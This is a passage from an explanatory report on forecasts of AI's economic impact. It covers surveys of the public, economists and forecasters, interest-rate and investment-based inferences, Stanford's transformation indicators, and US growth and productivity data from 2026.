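Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 to compare the scenarios with public opinion. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. They also asked how often people would use AI, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a job in a new occupation.

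Fifty-two percent of respondents expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030. For a Nobel-level discovery, 39% expected AI to make one by then, and 40% said it never would. The median respondent expected AI to be able to handle six of the eight tasks, but expected people to use it for only 40% of what it could do.

When Korinek and colleagues put each respondent's answers into the model, the median result was close to the substantial scenario. GDP was 8.6% above its path without AI, growth was 5.3%, and unemployment was 4.6%. For the middle half of respondents, the GDP gain ranged from 3% to 19%.

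Respondents never forecast GDP or unemployment themselves. These figures come from only 3,259 people, because the survey asked some respondents about 2027 and others skipped questions or were unsure. Many respondents expected less change in their own work than in the economy. Cognitive workers thought AI would be able to do 71% of the listed tasks by 2030, but thought only 27% of their own hours went to tasks it could do.

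### Exposed occupations and young workers so far

Korinek and colleagues find that AI has had fairly muted effects on employment and wages in US economic data so far, which matches all three of their scenarios for 2026. They start from the share of each occupation's working time that goes to tasks for which people make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They count a task at half weight if Claude only assists. This share averages 22% for cognitive occupations, 1% for the others and 14% overall.

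Even in those tasks, people do most of the work without AI. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Since these firms use it for only some of their work, the model assumes AI is involved in 10% of the affected work in mid-2026. That is 1.4% of all work, enough to raise total factor productivity by about 0.3%. The scenarios hardly diverge until after 2027, so little change in today's labour statistics doesn't rule out the extreme scenario.

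The clearest warning sign concerns entry-level workers. Anthropic (2026) concludes in its June policy framework that US employment has grown more slowly for these workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, citing 2025 research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations is mixed, according to Korinek and colleagues. One paper they cite, by José Azar and two co-authors, is titled *AI is already eroding wages*.

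Job growth may slow in occupations exposed to AI even if AI isn't the cause. Software companies, for example, might hire fewer beginners because borrowing has become more expensive or because they hired too many people earlier. To isolate AI's effect, researchers have to compare workers who faced the same business conditions but differed in their exposure to AI.

The Anthropic Institute's model suggests why young people might notice automation first. In normal times, about 7% of cognitive workers leave their jobs each year, so firms can cut their cognitive workforce by up to that much annually without layoffs, by not replacing those who leave. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by only 3.9% in three and a half years. People with jobs might therefore see little change, while people looking for their first job would find fewer openings. The model can't show this directly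 because it has no age groups.

Trammell and Korinek list experiments in which AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers, including in coding, customer service and writing, although it widened the gap in debating and among entrepreneurs in developing countries. A tool that helps beginners most should make them more attractive to hire. If firms are instead hiring fewer beginners because of AI, they are probably using it to replace them rather than to assist them.

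## What forecasters, financial markets and economic data show so far

All of these models depend on assumptions about AI that nobody can check yet. Some outside evidence comes from forecasters who don't rely on a single model, from investors, and from growth statistics.

### Fast AI progress and 2.5% growth

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent forecasting record) and 401 members of the US public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study with several universities. The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year, a little above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

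The respondents did not expect AI to stall. They gave probabilities for three scenarios, each describing what AI could do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

| Scenario | Software work AI can do | What robots can do | Economists' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance jobs that take a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people | 47% |
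| Rapid | More than any freelance engineer | Help in any home or factory | 14% |

The other groups gave similar probabilities. AI has improved quickly since the survey closed, and its software skills have probably already reached the level of the slow scenario.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. The economists' 80% range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%. They thought labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI.

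These growth forecasts are low for a world in which machines outperform people at most cognitive and physical work. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth could exceed 30% if such machines were cheap enough. Economists explained that businesses take years to reorganise, power plants and data centres are slow to build, and no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Some added that GDP could be lower if many people stopped working. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth in 2030, but a weaker reason to expect it in 2050, when firms would have had the machines for twenty years.

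### Disagreement about what capable AI would do

Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues could test this because each respondent estimated the probability of each scenario and forecast growth under it.

Suppose two economists both expect growth of 3.5% if AI progress is rapid and 2.5% otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.4 percentage points. Now suppose both put the chance at 14% and still expect 2.5% growth otherwise, but one expects rapid progress to bring 3% growth and the other 15%. Their overall forecasts differ by about 1.7 points.

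Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about the long run was of the second kind. People also disagreed more within groups than between them.

However, the scenarios only describe AI in 2030. If two people agree about 2030 but disagree about how much AI will improve between 2030 and 2050, their forecasts for 2050 will differ, and the method counts this as disagreement about AI's effects. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that everything depends on the next few years of AI progress than against Cunningham's view in general.

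### Fourteen estimates with a gap in the middle

Published estimates are much further apart than the survey medians. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, collected 14 estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points, and the lowest is Acemoglu's 0.07. The other two are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh's model, and 30, from GATE.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) calculates that by 2035 the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts would be nearly a quadrillion dollars.

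The twelve low estimates are not independent, because several use Acemoglu's inputs or method. International Monetary Fund researchers applied his inputs to Europe almost unchanged and got 0.2 points a year. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which got 0.15, also used his assumption that firms can profitably automate 23% of exposed tasks. Researchers at the European Central Bank used his method. If AI has made those inputs outdated, several of the estimates are too low for the same reason.

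The highest of the twelve, at 2.8 points, comes from Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. In 2023 they assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive and that these workers produce about 60% of output. That gives a gain of 18% over ten years, or 1.8 points a year. They added another point a year for faster innovation.

The two highest figures come from models in which AI eventually does every task, so they are not straightforward predictions. Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, has said he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years.

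In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. According to Asterisk, the median superforecaster said 5% and the median AI expert 25%. The institute rewarded participants for explaining their reasons clearly and for predicting the other group's answers, but the gap widened. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts' was still 25%.

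A smaller study then had 22 people spend 20 to 80 hours each on the other side's arguments, until they could summarise those arguments to their opponents' satisfaction. Their forecasts still did not converge. The Asterisk essay, written by a sceptic, attributes this to weak arguments on both sides, which leave people's starting beliefs in place. The economic models fit this explanation, since the same equations can produce 2.5% growth or explosive growth, depending on the inputs.

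The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, so their record is weak evidence of skill at predicting 2100. The AI experts may have chosen their field because they already expected AI to matter. The divide may also look wider than it is because people with dramatic views publish more. In the later survey, the AI experts' median forecast was 2.5%, the same as everyone else's.

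### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

Investors who expected explosive growth would want to save less, because someone who expects to be ten times richer soon has little reason to give up spending today. Borrowers would therefore have to offer high interest rates to attract savings. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish modeled this argument in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* adds that more productive capital would also push up interest rates.

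If people were certain about future growth, the standard formula would be

real interest rate = ρ + g/ψ

The real rate is the interest rate after inflation. Here ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, and ψ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. If ρ is 2% and ψ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 4%. If everyone expected growth of 2% for ten years and then 10% for twenty, growth would average 7.3%, and a thirty-year bond should pay about 9.3% after inflation.

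In May 2026, thirty-year US government bonds that protect investors from inflation paid 2.7%, according to Wachter and Wachter. Investors in general are clearly not certain that explosive growth is coming. But the formula gives a rate of 4% even without AI, so changes in rates are more informative than their level. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab classed the ten-year real rate as mild evidence of a transformation, up from neutral in June.

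That rise has other possible causes. US consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October. Brown (2026) notes in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that strong growth gives the central bank more room to raise rates. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also push rates up, whether or not the investment pays off.

### How a boom could hide from the bond market

Economists can infer much less from interest rates about a small chance of explosive growth. Wachter and Wachter modelled an economy in which an AI boom has a 4% chance of occurring each year. Once AI dominates the economy, each boom raises consumption by about 93%, which adds 3.7 percentage points to expected growth. With ψ at 1, the real interest rate would rise by 3.7 points if that extra growth were certain, but it rises much less because the growth is uncertain.

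| Risk aversion | Safe real rate without AI | Safe real rate with AI booms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Cautious investors will still buy a safe bond at a low interest rate because it is most useful in years without a boom, when people are poorer. At a risk aversion of 3, the chance of a boom mainly affects shares, which have to return about 3 percentage points more than safe bonds to attract buyers.

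Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay. If growth were 2 percentage points higher for thirty years, US debt would fall from about 120% of GDP to 65%, other things equal. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the lower risk of default could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in interest rates.

The formula also assumes that savers share in the growth. Workers who expect AI to cut their wages should save more, which would lower rates. Investors who expect explosive growth may not bet on it through bonds, because they might win only when they were already rich, as with the public bet on 15% growth.

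### What $2.5 trillion of investment implies

Wachter and Wachter rely more on the behaviour of five companies: Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Together, these companies invested $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. Their investment was forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027. Wachter and Wachter asked how much more productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even.

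AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year. If the $155 billion in 2022 was just enough to replace what wore out, the companies owned about $620 billion of equipment. In the model, a company wants equipment in proportion to its productivity. If productivity rises by a factor m, the companies have to spend 620 × (m − 0.75) in the first year to reach the new level, and then 620 × 0.25m in each of the next three years to stay there. Setting the total equal to investment from 2024 to 2027 gives

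620 × (1.75m − 0.75) = 2,452

so m is about 2.7. Since AI was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, this adds about 5% to US output by 2030.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for up to two more booms of the same size, each with a 50% chance.

| Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
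| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The average gain, weighted by these probabilities, is about 26%, or 3.3% a year over seven years. But only the first row comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probability because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, so the average mostly reflects that choice.

The long-run estimate comes from share prices. Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, pay dividends worth about 1.1% of their share prices each year. If investors require a real return of 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. That 8% includes an assumed 5-point premium for the risk of owning shares, and with a 3-point premium the implied growth is below 5%. Companies also buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total dividends. So the 7% is weak evidence about growth in the whole economy.

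A simpler problem with the investment figures is that the companies could be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications firms laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Companies in a race may also each invest as if they will win, although they can't all win. Wachter and Wachter tried to allow for this by calculating m separately for each company, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The results ranged from 2 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so a race alone does not explain the spending.

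Three-quarters of the $2,452 billion came from forecasts for 2026 and 2027, and no company had given official guidance for 2027. The spending is good evidence that these companies expect AI to become a much bigger business, but weaker evidence about economic growth, because AI companies can also profit by taking customers from other firms, which adds little to total output.

### Nordhaus's tests and Stanford's twelve indicators

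A different approach is to look for early signs of takeoff in economic statistics. In the study that Davidson used in 2021, William Nordhaus found that most signs were absent in US data up to 2014. Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists six indicators from Nordhaus's paper:

- Capital easily replaces labour.
- Productivity growth is rising.
- Capital's share of income is rising.
- Capital is growing faster than output.
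- Computers and software make up a rising share of capital.
- More productivity growth is escaping the official statistics.

The lab's Takeoff Tracker, since renamed the Transformation Tracker, uses three of these: productivity growth, capital's share and the share of information capital. Two of the others are hard to measure regularly. The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could move either way. The ratio might rise while firms build machines in advance, but in the models of AI workers, the fastest growth requires capital that produces a lot relative to its cost, which implies a low ratio.

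The tracker follows 12 indicators. For each one, the lab estimates how much it normally fluctuates, usually from data for 1997 to 2019, and simulates what would have happened if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong evidence. These were the readings on 1 July 2026:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
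|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of business equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |

The supply-chain measures track how much of each dollar spent on a product ultimately goes to capital, including capital at the producer's suppliers. If machines could build more machines without people, this share would approach 100% for some products. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

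If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the 12 indicators would give a mild or strong reading by chance. Six did, and none pointed the other way. But many of the indicators move together, so the six readings are not independent evidence. Because the comparison is with 2010, an old upward trend can also count as strong evidence just by continuing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends, and these trends began well before current AI.

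All three measures of growth and productivity in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker are neutral. Philip Trammell, who works on the tracker, says in the June version that the data contain little evidence of a rapid wave of automation.

### US growth of 4.3% in the third quarter

In the newest figures, the US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% from July to September 2026, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). The bureau's first estimate for July to September was 3.4%. An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year. Over the three months, the economy grew by about 1.1%.

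US quarterly growth often varies widely. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn 2026) reports an early estimate of 2.9% for the last quarter of 2026. The average since 1947 is 3.1%.

AI investment clearly helped growth. In the first estimate for the third quarter, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7%, software investment at 9.6% and investment in computers and similar equipment at 37.4% (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). But GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a US company buys $1 billion of servers from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $1 billion and GDP does not change.

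Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) therefore calls AI investment's net contribution "more modest". Based on the first estimate, it attributes most of the improvement from the second quarter to inventories (goods that firms had produced but not yet sold). Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate for late 2025 that AI investment, which covers building AI systems but not using them, accounted for about a fifth of the year's 2.2% growth, or roughly 0.4 percentage points.

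Productivity is a better place to look for the effects of using AI. Output per hour at US nonfarm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first estimate, made before GDP was revised up, was 3.6%. Over the whole year, productivity rose by 2.4%, close to its average annual growth of 2.2% since 1947.

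Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks the gains from AI have begun. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he put 2025 productivity growth at about 2.7%, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade. He believes companies spent years investing in AI and reorganising around it, and are now entering a "harvest phase".

That reading now looks less secure. The Fortune article cited a large downward revision in job growth while output kept rising, with growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 expected to be 3.7%. The latest figure is 0.2%, so output at the end of the year was about 0.9% lower than it would have been at the expected rate. Productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was also below his figure of 2.7%, although a harvest phase should bring larger gains as more firms learn to use AI.

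### Why the early data fit several models

Small changes in growth take a long time to detect. Suppose productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, for reasons unrelated to AI, and economists know its old average exactly. They need (2/increase)² years of data for an increase, measured in percentage points, to exceed twice the standard error of the new average.

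| Extra growth per year | Where it comes from | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | Acemoglu | 400 |
| 0.5 points | Jones and Tonetti's slower case, by 2075 | 16 |
| 1.1 points | Aghion and Bunel | about 3 |
| 3 points | Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, in its last year | less than 1 |

Productivity growth of 2.4% is 1 percentage point above the average Brynjolfsson gives for the past decade. By this calculation, growth would have to stay at that rate for about four years to stand out from ordinary variation, and economists would still have to show that AI was the cause.

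Several models also predict the same early signs. Capital's share of income has been rising for decades, as Jones and Tonetti's account of past automation predicts, but it would also rise at the start of a growth explosion driven by AI workers. A growing stock of computers is consistent with a takeoff, a bubble or an ordinary technology boom. Labour-market studies are also hard to interpret, because young workers may struggle to find jobs for reasons other than AI.

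Faster progress inside AI companies doesn't have to show up in GDP yet, either. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, but productivity growth could still be 2% if other firms are slow to use those models, or if the models are still poor at most physical work. Davidson and colleagues' network model can also cross its threshold long before the change shows up in growth statistics.

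The data provide stronger evidence against models that predict large, immediate effects. GATE's default run, which predicts world growth of 23% in 2027, already looks wrong. So does any forecast that equates today's chatbots with millions of new workers. In Jones and Tonetti's faster case, where every industry improves like computing, growth starts at 4.2%. One quarter of 4.3% growth is not evidence for that case, but several years at that rate would be.

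Models in which AI's effect on growth starts small are hard to tell apart using early data. Suppose AI adds 0.2 percentage points to growth this year. That contribution could stay the same, making AI a minor part of ordinary progress, or it could double every year and reach 6.4 points in five years. This year's growth figures would be the same in both cases.
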